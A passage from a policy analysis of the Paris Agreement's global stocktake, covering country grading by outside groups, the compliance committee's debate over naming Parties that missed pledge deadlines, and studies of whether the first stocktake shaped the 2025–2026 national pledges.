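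The lack of a national benchmark also weakens a duty that the treaty arguably contains. Peeters suggests that each new pledge must at least explain how the country's effort contributes to the collective progress assessed in the stocktake. Without a benchmark, a ministry can meet that duty with a few general sentences.

A finding about Norland could help its government see which part of its policy to fix. Norland's pledge may be too small, its policies too weak to fulfil the pledge, or its funding for poorer countries too low. Each problem requires a different remedy from a different ministry.

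Sceptics can reply that governments already know their weaknesses and lack only the will to correct them, which is plausible for a large state with its own climate modellers but much less so for a small ministry with few staff. But a finding's usefulness to the government it covers doesn't alone justify publication, since a confidential letter would inform Norland's government just as well. The reasons to publish come from the other two arguments, that other governments need to see who is doing their share and that voters need to see whether their own government is doing so.

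### Outsiders fill the gap

After governments declined in Lima to review one another's pledges, other organizations began reviewing them. EcoEquity's *"Equity Working Group" submission to the Global Stocktake* (2022) says that governments "could not agree on even a vague and toothless assessment" of individual pledges, which left the job to activists and researchers. One result was the independent Global Stocktake (iGST), a civil society consortium of modellers, analysts and campaigners. The iGST Equity Working Group's *The Equity Landscape* says the consortium aims to support the official process and push for a robust result.

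The consortium has made submissions to the official stocktake. An assessment of a named country can enter the process this way, though it should not appear in the outputs.

Other groups grade countries directly. *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*, from the CVF-V20, an alliance of climate-vulnerable countries, rates each Party's 2030 target green, orange or red by comparing it with the country's fair share. The Climate Change Performance Index (CCPI) bases 20 per cent of each country's score on climate policy, which it assesses with the help of about 450 national experts.

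The Climate Action Tracker, an independent scientific project, has rated governments since 2009 and also publishes collective findings. Its *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to "irrecoverable overshoot"*, released during COP31 in November 2026, reported that collective action had stalled for the fifth consecutive year. Readers can then look up individual countries on the Tracker, which they can't do in the official outcome.

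### How the Climate Action Tracker grades a country

Climate Action Tracker compares each government with two standards: what the country would do if the world cut emissions as cheaply as possible, and what it ought to do in fairness. India is a good example because its two standards are far apart. The Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) uses India and the European Union as illustrations.

The Tracker finds the cheapest path by starting with global scenarios from the IPCC in which emissions fall wherever it costs least to cut them. These scenarios give results for regions, which the Tracker scales down to countries according to economic structure, GDP and population. The resulting "modelled domestic pathway" for India shows how far emissions inside its borders should fall, regardless of who pays for the cuts.

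The Tracker estimates each country's fair share by combining estimates from published studies with its own calculations. The studies rest on different principles, including responsibility for past emissions, ability to pay, potential for cutting emissions, equal emissions per person and the need for development. The Tracker then derives how much each country may emit at different levels of warming. A country whose emissions fall in the 2–3 °C band, for example, is making an effort that would lead to 2–3 °C of warming if every country made a comparable one.

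India's fair share of emissions under a 1.5 °C limit is higher than its domestic pathway to that limit allows, so other countries should pay for the additional cuts. The EU's fair share requires deeper cuts than its domestic pathway does, and it can make up the difference by financing cuts abroad. Many developed countries would have to cut their emissions to around zero within a decade or less to meet their fair share entirely at home.

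The Tracker then rates a government's policies and pledges separately, on a five-step scale. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology*, which sets out the current version, names the steps "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible", "Almost sufficient", "Insufficient", "Highly insufficient" and "Critically insufficient". A country such as India receives three ratings:

- The Tracker compares current policies with the fair share, because it doesn't expect a developing country to do more than that with its own money.
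- It compares the conditional pledge, which depends on foreign support, with the domestic pathway.
- It compares the unconditional pledge with the fair share.

The Tracker averages the two pledge ratings, then averages the result with the policy rating. If a country falls between two categories, it gets the poorer one, on the ground that governments need to act on all fronts. For countries that should be funding others, the fair-share rating includes a rating for climate finance. Net-zero targets don't count towards the overall grade.

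### Changing one assumption about fairness

The second column of the table below gives invented ratings for a hypothetical country in India's position. The scale runs from 5 ("1.5°C compatible") to 1 ("Critically insufficient").

| Element and standard | Original formula | More generous formula | Stricter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies, against fair share | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Conditional pledge, against domestic pathway | 3 | 3 | 3 |
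| Unconditional pledge, against fair share | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Average of the two pledges | 3.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Average of policies and pledges | 3.75 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Overall grade | Insufficient | Almost sufficient | Highly insufficient |

The three columns use the same emissions, policies and pledges for the country, and differ only in the formula for fair shares. The more generous formula might give more weight to past emissions, which helps countries that industrialized late, while the stricter one might give more weight to current emissions, which helps countries that already emit a lot per person. Switching between these two formulas moves the country across three of the five grades.

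Because the Tracker rounds down, a modest dispute about fairness may or may not change the overall grade. If the stricter formula lowered the two fair-share ratings by one step instead of two, every rating would be 3 and the country would still be "Insufficient".

Real grades have also depended on the Tracker's choices. Until 2021 it rated only governments' targets, and only against fair shares. Climate Action Tracker explains that Ethiopia, Kenya and The Gambia do well on that standard even though their emissions continue or rise in a way the world can't sustain. It then added the domestic pathway, against which such countries can do worse. In an earlier revision, Climate Action Tracker's *Equitable emissions reductions under the Paris Agreement* split the old "Sufficient" category into one for 1.5 °C and one for 2 °C. A government rated "Sufficient" could have dropped into the weaker 2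 °C category without changing anything.

### Who decides what is fair?

Critics of country scores can therefore object that the scorer's values decide the rank. Climate Action Tracker's own *Comparability of effort* acknowledges that there is "no single, agreed framework" for a fair contribution, and that judgements of fairness depend on governments' viewpoints and interests. IGSD's *Fair Share Memo* (2023) finds that different approaches produce a wide range of results. It also recounts a dispute over "grandfathering", which allots future emissions to countries in proportion to their present ones. The IPCC noted that some critics consider this biased against developing countries and morally "perverse".

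The Tracker draws on many studies, which reduces the influence of any one of them but gives weight to whatever researchers happened to publish. It makes other choices itself, such as counting policies and pledges equally. It also leaves forests and land use out of its main rating because those emissions fluctuate so much from year to year. They are a major part of the total in some countries, which the Tracker flags but grades on the rest of their emissions.

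Supporters of scores reply that a published method exposes these judgements to criticism. Anyone who rejects the Tracker's idea of fairness can ignore the fair-share ratings and look only at the comparison with the domestic pathway. The online tool from CVF-V20 lets users change the parameters themselves. Governments that call their own pledges fair are making value judgements too, usually without showing how they reached them.

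Publishing a range also shows which findings depend on a theory of fairness. If a country falls short even under the formula most generous to it, its critics can say so without settling what fairness means. If its grade depends on the formula, reviewers can report the range and let readers choose among the formulas.

I find this reply convincing for the separate ratings and much less so for the overall grade.

 

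Few people who see "Highly insufficient" in a headline will read the method, and a single grade cannot show a range. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for publishing Norland's pledge, its expected cut and several estimates of its fair share than for ranking Norland 49th out of 50.

### What an unofficial score lacks

Governments don't have to respond to grades from outside groups such as the Climate Action Tracker, because the duty in Article 14 to take the stocktake into account applies only to its official outcome. An official finding about a country would fall under that duty, so the country's next pledge would have to address it in some way.

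Outside scores are also easier to dismiss. Peeters notes that Parties have contested reports by non-state organizations, and repeats van Asselt's question of which body could be "a truly independent, apolitical gatekeeper of information". A state with a bad result would find it harder to call the method biased if governments had approved it in advance. Official reviewers could also have the authority to request missing data and publish the government's reply beside their finding. An outside group can ask for the data and a reply, but the government doesn't have to provide them.

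Outside scores might carry more weight at the special event under the UN Secretary-General where the 2018 rules invite Parties to present their new pledges. Peeters expects that governments could receive praise or blame there, and that campaigners and the media could criticize those that stay away. But attendance is voluntary, and the blame would still come from outsiders.

An official score would be harder to produce than the Tracker's ratings. The Tracker can call a government's policies "Critically insufficient" without anyone's permission. For an official score, governments would first have to agree on a formula for fair shares, and each could work out beforehand the grade it would get under each proposed formula.

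## The case for two separate tracks

The Paris Agreement produces official findings about individual countries, but Parties agreed to keep them separate from the stocktake, in a procedure with its own reports, experts and committee. In principle, this two-track design lets governments adopt a collective text without fighting over which countries to name, while anyone can still look up how a particular country is doing. How well it works depends on what reviewers are allowed to conclude about a country, how soon they publish and who reads the result.

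### One Party's way through the procedure

Suppose Norland, the rich country in the invented methane agreement, had instead made its pledge under the Paris Agreement and was likewise on course for only 3 of the 12 million tonnes.

Norland first reports on itself. Every two years it must submit a biennial transparency report, which contains an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its pledge. As a developed country, it must also report the support it has given to poorer countries. (The least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion.) Under decision 18/CMA.1, the 2018 rules on reporting, Norland chooses its own indicators of progress and projects its future emissions under current policies. A careful reader can therefore work out from Norland's own report that it is nine million tonnes short of its pledge.

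Next, a team of technical experts checks whether the report follows the guidelines, considers how Norland is carrying out its pledge and identifies "areas of improvement". These areas concern reporting, not climate policy, so the team can recommend that Norland explain how it estimates leaks from its gas pipelines, but not that it repair them. Decision 18/CMA.1 forbids the experts to make political judgements or to review whether a Party's pledge, domestic action or support is adequate. EnviroNews Nigeria describes the guiding principles as "facilitative, non-intrusive and respectful of national sovereignty".

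Other governments then question Norland, in a step called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. They send written questions, and Norland's delegates present their report and answer further questions at one of the twice-yearly negotiating sessions. Every Party has to take part, and the secretariat makes arrangements to include any Party whose report is more than 12 months late. A delegate can ask why Norland is so far behind, but nobody draws a conclusion from the answer. In Lima, some developing countries had criticized an earlier version of this exercise for the same reason.

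The last body Norland might meet is the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC), which has 12 members and 12 alternates. C2ES says the committee can take up an issue in four cases: a Party refers itself, a Party fails to submit something or take part in the questioning, a Party's reports contain significant and persistent inconsistencies, or many Parties share a systemic problem.

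When a submission is missing, the committee must open a case, and it doesn't need anyone's complaint or consent. This rule covers pledges, mandatory reports, participation in the questioning and the information that developed countries owe about future climate finance. PAICC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026) describes a case the committee opened in March 2026 because one Party had no pledge in the public registry that covered the current date. By July the Party had communicated a new pledge and the committee closed the case. Neither report identifies the Party.

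Even an automatic rule can cause political disagreement. The committee's members disagree about which Parties count as developed and so must submit the finance information. Some would go by how a country describes itself in its biennial report, others by a list attached to the 1992 climate convention. Until they settle this, they can't say with confidence which Parties have failed to submit it.

If Norland's reports were significantly and persistently inconsistent with the guidelines, however, the committee could discuss the problem only with Norland's consent. According to PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026), members had 43 final expert reviews in front of them in July 2026 but still lacked criteria for deciding which inconsistencies are "significant" and "persistent".

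The committee's remedies are mild. It can talk to the Party, help it approach funds and other sources of support, or recommend an action plan. It can also issue "findings of fact", a power negotiators argued about in Katowice, but only on the matters that open a case automatically. It can't impose penalties, and when it looks into a missing document, it may not judge the contents of the documents the Party did submit.

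| Step | What sets it off | What may come out of it | What reviewers may not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biennial report | A deadline every two years | Norland's own figures on its pledge and progress | Norland writes the report, so no outsider concludes anything |
| Expert review | Norland's report | "Norland should explain how it estimates pipeline leaks" | That its pledge, policies or finance are too weak |
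| Questioning by other Parties | The biennial cycle, even without a report | A record of questions and answers | Any verdict |
| Committee, automatic | A missing pledge, report, finance submission or appearance | "Norland has not submitted its report" | Anything about the quality of a pledge or report |
| Committee, with consent | Significant and persistent inconsistencies in reporting | Advice on how to fix the reporting | That Norland should cut more |

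The committee has no case to open over Norland's nine-million-tonne shortfall, because Norland has a pledge, files its reports and answers questions. The committee would, however, send a letter to a middle-income country that beat its target but never submitted a report.

### Should the committee name the silent Parties?

New pledges were due in February 2025. At its 13th meeting that April, the committee decided to notify the governments that had missed the deadline. PAICC (2025) recorded 33 more pledges between July and October that year, and another 75 arrived by the end of March 2026. The committee closed each of those cases.

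By March 2026, 28 Parties had provided no information about their missing pledges or reports, despite several reminders. Committee members discussed whether the report on their next meeting should name any Party that had still neither submitted nor answered by then. They disagreed and deferred the question. Meanwhile, they wrote to each of the 28, asking for information or a consultation and pointing out that the committee "shall take appropriate measures".

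By the end of the July meeting, 45 of the 194 Parties had not communicated new pledges, and 14 of the 119 Parties that must submit biennial reports still owed at least one required document. The silent group had shrunk to 12. Since March, 16 Parties had replied to the committee about their pledges and three about their reports. The individual letters may have prompted these replies, or governments may have wanted to avoid being named, since the committee's March report, published at the end of April, had discussed naming. The two explanations are hard to separate, and some ministries may simply have had an answer ready by then.

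In July, the members again disagreed about naming Parties. They decided to invite the 12 Parties to a consultation at the 18th meeting to learn what was delaying them. At that meeting, the members would also discuss whether to name them in the annual report, "depending on their response". The provisional agenda for the meeting, scheduled for 1–4 September, includes the annual report (PAICC, 2026).

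The choice of document matters because the annual report goes to the Parties. At Belém, for instance, PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025) came under item 16 of the provisional agenda. The assembly that adopts the stocktake would therefore also receive the names of the silent Parties, but in a document it did not write.

The meeting reports mention "divergent views" without recording who held them or why. Opponents of naming could cite the committee's description of itself as non-adversarial and non-punitive, repeated in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). They could add that a government at war or short of staff needs help more than publicity, and may be less willing to accept help from a body that has just embarrassed it. Supporters could answer that the committee had already offered help repeatedly,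 and that a government too stretched to write a pledge can usually still answer a letter.

Naming Parties would also disclose less than it seems to, because the public registry already shows which 45 have not submitted new pledges. Only the committee and the secretariat know which governments ignored the letters. That information would help other Parties distinguish a government that is struggling and says so from one that won't engage, but it would reveal nothing about emissions.

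The committee's rules require it to seek consensus, but as a last resort three quarters of the members present and voting can decide. If all 12 voted, nine would be enough. The reports on the March and July meetings record no vote on naming. Although the members serve as individual experts, not as delegates, they were as cautious on this question as a conference of governments.

### Counting the missing pledges at COP31

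The governments at COP31 in Antalya dealt with the same gap in a political text. The first draft of the summit's main decision, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), dated 16 November, would have commended the 163 Parties that had communicated new pledges by 9 November and urged the others to do so as soon as possible. In the UNFCCC draft of 22 November, the number was 167. That left 27 of the 194 Parties without a new pledge, and the paragraph does not name them.

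This was consistent with what Parties had asked for. The COP31 Presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026) reports that, before the drafting, Parties called for a "non-punitive" and "non-prescriptive" text that would also urge the remaining Parties to make their submissions. A count followed by a general appeal satisfies both requests.

The committee's July report is slightly tougher than the Antalya draft, which praised the Parties that had submitted. In the report, the committee "noted with concern" that 12 Parties had neither submitted nor replied. Readers of the draft couldn't tell whether a missing government was working on its pledge or not responding at all.

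The Parties did not adopt the decision. The presidency's final proposal, UNFCCC's *Antalya Pact* (2026), came out shortly after noon on 22 November and failed that day. Carbon Brief reports that the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, saying it threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels. Many developing countries had been willing to adopt the text despite its shortcomings. Neither account attributes the failure to the paragraph on pledges. Leaving out the names of countries doesn't guarantee that governments will adopt a text.

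### What separation protects

The collapse in Antalya is also the best recent argument for separate tracks. The reports and reviews survived even though the decision recording their numbers was rejected. By 17 November, Parties had submitted 140 first biennial reports, experts had completed 112 reviews and 80 Parties had taken part in the questioning. None of this depended on agreement about fossil fuels. If the only official assessment of Norland had been a paragraph in the Antalya pact, it would have been lost with the rest of the pact.

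Separate tracks also let experts criticize individual countries without putting the collective decision at risk. Governments adopt collective texts by consensus, so naming the 27 Parties without a new pledge in November would have given each of them a reason to hold up the whole decision. In the individual track, experts can publish a review even if the government dislikes it. The government may comment, but other countries don't have to make concessions to get it published.

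The tracks can still share evidence. Biennial reports are among the inputs to the stocktake, and the committee is preparing its own input to the second stocktake, on what it calls general issues. If many governments say they missed the deadline because they lacked money or emissions data, the committee can report that pattern without naming them. That pattern would help explain part of the collective shortfall in the stocktake, while the individual cases stay with the committee.

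The two tracks need to be connected, so that a reader who learns from the stocktake that the world is behind can find out which countries are behind. In the methane agreement, the reviewers could publish the total of 70 million tonnes with a link to 50 national reviews, each giving the pledge and the expected cut in the same units. Comparable national reviews are harder to produce in the climate process, because governments write their pledges in different forms.

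### Nobody judges whether a pledge is enough

Critics of the two-track design can object that neither track judges whether a single country's pledge is adequate. The stocktake can establish that all the pledges together are too weak, and the expert reviewers can describe Norland's progress towards its own pledge, but nobody may officially conclude that 12 million tonnes was too little for a country as rich as Norland. If every Party kept an inadequate pledge, all the individual reviews could be favourable while the world missed its goal.

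Governments are divided on whether to make the question easier to answer. *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the negotiations in Antalya over what future pledges should contain. The EU, the UK, Canada and several other developed countries, along with the small island states and the least developed countries, wanted pledges to be quantifiable and comparable, partly so that Parties could assess countries' emission cuts. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, the African Group, the Arab Group and India defended each government's right to design its own pledge. Egypt objected to calls for pledges aligned with 1.5 °C, saying "there is no definition" of what that would mean for a country. The Parties reached no agreement, and the item moves to next year's agenda.

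One reply is that separating the tracks didn't cause the problem, because governments have no common formula for fair shares and merging the tracks wouldn't supply one. Outside groups that do judge pledges also need data, which the individual track provides. For example, *G20 Countries Have Submitted Climate Progress Reports for the First Time* (Elliott, World Resources Institute, 2026) uses the biennial reports to examine whether the largest economies are on course.

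This is a fair defence of the ban on judging whether a pledge is adequate, but a weaker defence of the restrictions on judging action, because reviewers can measure a country's action against its own pledge. The current rules let reviewers consider that progress. Stronger rules could require them to open every review with a sentence on it, such as "Norland's policies will deliver a quarter of what it promised." The individual track could be this direct and still be separate from the collective one.

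### Late reviews and few readers

The first biennial reports were due at the end of 2024, and the second are due on 31 December 2026. Six weeks before the second deadline, 114 of the 194 Parties had not yet faced questions in the first round. About 37 Parties were scheduled for each of the 2026 sessions. At that rate, with two sessions a year, questioning nearly all the rest would take until about mid-2028, some three and a half years after the first reports were due. The next round of questioning is supposed to start in late 2027, so the two rounds would overlap.

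The pace has improved. The number of Parties that had completed the questioning rose from 12 by March 2026 to 49 by July and 80 by mid-November, and the committee credited the secretariat with running the third session more efficiently. Expert reviews rose from 84 in July to 112 in November. Money is a recurring constraint. The committee has stressed that expert reviews need sufficient funding, and it consults Parties by video because it can't pay for meetings in person.

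Including the individual reviews in the stocktake would probably make the delay worse. The stocktake would have to wait for the slowest of 194 reviews, or go ahead with findings about only some countries, which the countries named would call unfair. With two tracks, the Parties can finish the collective assessment in 2028 even if a few dozen individual reviews are incomplete. However, a government may be several years into a failing policy before other Parties question it in public.

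Few people follow the individual track closely. C2ES concedes that compliance "may not generate the same levels of attention" as new targets. Seven observers registered for the committee's March meeting, none from a non-governmental organization, and eleven registered for the July meeting, including two from one such organization. Observers are not allowed to attend the discussions of individual cases.

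Defenders of the design can reply that a public record doesn't need a large audience as long as journalists and researchers use it, as some do. After the July meeting, changemakr.asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that 45 countries were in breach of the Agreement's rules, that Oman had since published its plan and that 12 had ignored the committee. A low profile may also make governments more willing to discuss their difficulties. Four Parties held consultations with the committee in autumn 2025, and one of them had communicated its pledge by March.

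But journalists can only publish what is on the record. The July report recorded that 12 governments had not answered but did not name them, so no voter in those countries could ask a minister about it. On this point the individual track is hardly more specific than the stocktake.

The Parties will have a chance to change this. They have asked the committee to review its own procedures for the first time, and its recommendations are due for adoption in November 2027. The Parties could then adopt a standing rule, for example that the annual report lists every Party that has missed a deadline by a year and left three reminders unanswered. Committee members would no longer have to decide whether to embarrass a particular government, and each government would know in advance that a reply would keep it off the list.

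## Whether the first stocktake changed national pledges

Defenders of collective findings expect them to influence individual governments without naming any. The pledges due in 2025 were the first chance to test this. The Parties had adopted the stocktake's outcome in December 2023, and each was supposed to explain in its next pledge how the outcome had informed it. Two studies published in June 2026 examine what governments wrote. Nearly all the governments mentioned the stocktake, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed their pledges.

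### Credit and overlap

*GST in NDCs* (Beuermann, Brandemann and colleagues, 2026), written for the German Environment Agency, reviews 75 pledges that governments had submitted by the end of January 2026. The EU submits one pledge for its 27 members, so the sample covers 101 countries and the EU, which together produce 81.25 per cent of global emissions. It includes 25 of the 30 largest emitters; the other five, including India, had not submitted in time.

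The researchers picked 14 passages on cutting emissions from the 2023 outcome and looked for each of them in each pledge. They distinguished two kinds of match. In the first, a government explicitly credits the stocktake, as the UK did when it wrote that it was committed to transitioning away from fossil fuels "in line with the outcomes of the GST". In the second, a government covers the same topic without linking it to the stocktake, for instance by announcing a solar programme. The researchers used NotebookLM, an AI tool, to find the relevant passages and checked its results against the pledges.

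Of the 75 pledges, 69 (92 per cent) mention the stocktake. In 53 of these, the government credits the stocktake in connection with at least one of the 14 passages. The other 16 mention it only in general terms or on matters such as adaptation and finance.

The table gives the number of pledges in each category for eight of the passages. The last column counts only pledges that credit the stocktake on that topic.

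| Topic in the 2023 outcome | Stocktake credited | Topic covered, stocktake not credited | Credited, with a quantified target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables and energy efficiency | 45 | 30 | 28 |
| Shift away from fossil fuels | 32 | 17 | 8 |
| Forests and ecosystems | 31 | 42 | 20 |
| Road transport | 26 | 41 | 12 |
| Coal power | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Sustainable consumption, circular economy | 16 | 48 | 6 |
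| Fossil fuel subsidies | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| Revisiting 2030 targets | 7 | 10 | not assessed |

Governments credited the stocktake on renewables and efficiency in 60 per cent of the pledges, on the shift away from fossil fuels in 43 per cent, on subsidies in 19 per cent and on revisiting 2030 targets in 9 per cent. Most governments that credited it on renewables also set a quantified target, but only a quarter of those that credited it on fossil fuels did. Some of those eight targets are for clean energy, such as Cambodia's target of getting 70 per cent of its electricity from renewables by 2030 and 72 per cent by 2035.

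The 60 per cent figure is generous because it counts any government that mentioned renewable energy or energy efficiency in connection with the stocktake. C2ES found in a different sample that only about a third of pledges explicitly referred to the goal of tripling renewable capacity.

The low figure for coal, however, is partly harmless, because many countries in the sample burn little or no coal for electricity and have no reason to discuss it. Beuermann and colleagues therefore roughly estimated which passages matter to which countries, using indicators such as coal's share of electricity generation. Almost half of the countries where coal does matter did not credit the stocktake on coal.

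These percentages give every pledge equal weight, so Tuvalu's counts as much as China's. China, Indonesia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia did not credit the stocktake on any of the 14 passages. Those four produce about 35 per cent of global emissions, and more than two fifths of the emissions the sample covers.

### The box for explaining the stocktake's influence

The standard pledge template has a subsection, 4c, for governments to explain how the stocktake informed their pledges. The template is mandatory in this round, but 12 of the 75 governments, including China's, did not provide the required information. Indonesia used the template but left out 4c.

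In their summary, Beuermann and colleagues also list Brazil among the large emitters that omitted the subsection. This looks like a mistake, because elsewhere in the study they find that Brazil credited the stocktake in nine passages, and *Lessons from GST1 and latest NDCs* (Pérez Català, Brandemann and colleagues, 2026) describes Brazil's subsection 4c as extensive.

Even a completed subsection may contain very little. Mexico wrote briefly that its pledge addresses the stocktake's results, without referring to any of them. The template permits this because its question covers the stocktake as a whole rather than particular passages.

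### Do stronger verbs get more attention?

The second study comes from IDDRI and the Wuppertal Institute. (The Wuppertal Institute also produced the first study, and the two have an author in common, so their agreement counts for less than that of two unconnected teams.)

Pérez Català and colleagues expected governments to respond more to passages of the 2023 outcome that used stronger verbs. In UN decisions, the choice of verb indicates how much pressure the text puts on governments. "Requests", "urges" and "calls on" are strong encouragement, "encourages" and "invites" leave the choice open, and "notes" and "emphasizes" involve no request. The researchers examined the pledges of Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa and could not confirm their expectation.

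Seven pledges are too few to settle the question, but the counts from the larger sample suggest the same answer. The Parties "requested" one another to revisit their 2030 targets, and seven governments credited the stocktake on that point. The Parties only "emphasized" the importance of protecting nature, yet 31 governments credited the stocktake on that. The energy passages are a better test because they all follow the same verb, "calls on". Even so, the number of pledges in which governments credited the stocktake ranges from 14 for subsidies to 45 for renewables and efficiency. The verb can't explain that difference, so the subject matter probably does.

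Beuermann and colleagues suggest another explanation, that governments respond to numbers. They recommend more quantified global benchmarks in the second stocktake because the most clearly quantified passages, on renewables and nature, had the most uptake. Those two topics have the most national targets. But slightly more governments credited the stocktake on shifting away from fossil fuels than on nature, even though the fossil fuel passage has no comparable benchmark. Renewables may also attract targets because they have become cheap and popular.

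### Phase-in travelled further than phase-out

Uptake of the stocktake was selective across the seven pledges. Nigeria included a table matching its measures to passages in the stocktake, and credited all 11 passages that the researchers examined. China mentioned the stocktake twice but credited none of the passages, although it covered almost all the topics. It left out fossil fuel subsidies and the shift away from fossil fuels, and its plans include new-generation coal power.

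India submitted its pledge in 2026, too late to be included in the larger study. It wrote that it had considered the stocktake's outcomes and cited the passage on fossil fuels, under which it listed a goal of about 60 per cent non-fossil power capacity by 2035. The word "coal" does not appear in the pledge. India could meet its goal while burning more coal than today, as long as it builds clean capacity faster.

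Pérez Català and colleagues found no policy for shifting away from fossil fuels in any of the seven pledges, and only one on coal power. Most of the policies concerned subjects they call low-friction, such as renewables, transport and coastal ecosystems, a pattern they describe as "cherry-picking".

They also sent questionnaires to researchers in nine countries, asking how the stocktake had affected national energy policy, including policy outside the pledges. The answers varied widely:

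- In India, the respondents reported that the government had expanded its renewable and efficiency programmes after the stocktake and had explicitly considered the outcome when it approved its 2035 targets.
- In Nigeria, the stocktake helped to frame the new pledge, which has firmer commitments on methane and on ending gas flaring by 2030 but does little to reduce oil and gas production.
- Senegal was working the recommendations into its long-term strategy, but they had hardly affected its oil and gas policy.
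- The respondents for Mexico and Argentina saw little or no effect, and Argentina sped up oil and gas development after 2023.

These judgements come from informed outsiders, so they are more useful than a keyword count but weaker than evidence from the ministries that wrote the pledges. Pérez Català and colleagues conclude that the stocktake did more to promote clean technologies than to phase out fossil fuels, and that it "has not fundamentally reshaped" the pledges, which domestic politics still influenced much more.

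The Brazilian researchers' answer illustrates a difficulty with global targets. They pointed out that Brazil can't triple the renewable share of its energy, because tripling it would bring the share above 100%. The 2023 target covers only the world's total capacity, so Brazil had to decide for itself how to contribute.

### What the new pledges add up to

The UN climate secretariat's own synthesis of the new pledges, published in October 2026, covers 154 countries with 71 per cent of global emissions. According to the AFP story in Muser Press, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), the pledges would bring emissions in 2035 to 6 per cent below their 2019 level, or 9 per cent if countries also meet their conditional targets. Limiting warming to 1.5 °C would require a cut of about 60 per cent, and staying below 2 °C a cut of 37 per cent.

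In 2025 the secretariat had estimated a cut of 10 per cent, which its head, Simon Stiell, updated to about 12 per cent in a message to Parties. The drop to 6 per cent does not mean that governments halved their ambition, because the United States has since left the Agreement and is no longer included in the calculation, and many pledges that the secretariat previously had to estimate have now arrived.

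In its October report, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the UN Environment Programme treats it as too late to keep to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. It therefore compares the pledges with a more lenient path, on which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035 to follow that path, and the new pledges would deliver 11–15 per cent, at most a third of what is needed.

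Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.6 °C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before. The Tracker concludes that the round of pledges has not meaningfully improved the outlook.

These totals limit how large the stocktake's effect on ambition can have been, unless something else was pulling pledges down at the same time. They don't rule out an effect, since the pledges might have been weaker without the stocktake. Stiell made a more encouraging comparison with projections from before the Paris Agreement, in which emissions rose by 20–48 per cent by 2035. But that improvement largely came before the stocktake and reflects everything that has happened since 2015, including the falling price of solar power.

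### Why none of this proves cause

The simplest problem is that a mention may be a formality, because every government using the template has to say how the stocktake informed its pledge. The United States credited the stocktake on nine of the 14 passages in the pledge it submitted under President Biden, but the Trump administration has disowned that pledge.

Governments can also credit the stocktake for things they had already decided. Beuermann and colleagues cite the EU pledge's target of at least 42.5 per cent renewable energy by 2030 as an example of a target on the stocktake's renewables passage. The EU had put that figure into law in October 2023, two months before the Parties adopted the outcome in Dubai. Nigeria's pledge includes the removal of fuel subsidies, which corresponds to the stocktake's passage on subsidies, but Pérez Català and colleagues attribute the reform mainly to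 pressure on public finances.

The counts may also miss real influence, because a ministry could raise a target in response to the stocktake without mentioning it. Some governments strengthened their 2030 targets without saying so in their new pledges, and Beuermann and colleagues noticed only when they compared old pledges with new ones. They acknowledge that when a government covers a topic without crediting the stocktake, their method can't distinguish hidden influence from plans that already existed.

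The third problem is the lack of a comparison group, which a better count would not solve. Every Party received the same outcome on the same day, so there is no group of otherwise similar governments that wrote pledges without it. Between December 2023 and the new pledges, governments also went through elections, energy shocks and further falls in the cost of clean technology. Any of these could have produced the same pattern, with governments eagerly taking up the call on renewables but saying nothing about coal.

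The best evidence that the first stocktake influenced national pledges is their wording. Governments that now use "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in their pledges very probably took the phrase from the compromise reached in Dubai. Beuermann and colleagues leave open whether the stocktake changed ambition or "merely provided a new vocabulary for existing domestic plans".

### Two readings of the same numbers

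Defenders of collective findings can point out that most governments took account of the stocktake, though they were free to ignore it. An early draft of the decision that later failed in Antalya, published by the UNFCCC, recognized a "positive uptake" of the stocktake's outcomes in the new pledges, a finding taken from the secretariat's synthesis. Defenders can add that countries were meant to respond selectively under the Paris Agreement. Pledges are nationally determined, and according to Pérez Català and colleagues, some countries regard the outcome as a menu of policy options. On this view, a country that takes up the outcome on renewables but not on coal has used the stocktake properly, and the stocktake's influence may grow over several rounds.

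Critics think governments chose what they wanted to do anyway. They can cite the request to revisit 2030 targets, which had the least uptake of any passage in the table and was the only one that asked governments to change an existing number by a set date. However, the request covered only Parties that had not yet revisited their targets, and only "as necessary", so some may have thought it did not apply to them. The same Antalya draft that recognized the positive uptake also asked Parties again to revisit and strengthen their pledges.

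Fairly strong evidence supports the critics' claim that governments responded selectively to the stocktake. But this doesn't show that the stocktake had no effect, because a government can choose the easy topics and still do more on them than it would have without the stocktake. It also doesn't show that country-specific findings would have worked better, since a government that ignored a global call to phase down coal might also have ignored one addressed to it by name.

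Beuermann and colleagues propose a reform that would make it harder for governments to pass over parts of the stocktake that apply to them. Each Party would use agreed indicators to determine which passages are relevant to it. A country that gets much of its electricity from coal would then have to report its policies and goals on coal or explain why it has none. No reviewer would judge the response, so the stocktake's findings could remain collective, but readers could see which governments had not responded to a relevant passage.

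### A study that could separate the readings

Researchers would first need to measure changes in pledges rather than mentions of the stocktake. They could compare each government's new pledge with its previous one, topic by topic, and record whether the government had added or strengthened a target. They would exclude decisions that governments had adopted before December 2023, like the EU's. The people coding the pledges should not see whether the government credited the stocktake.

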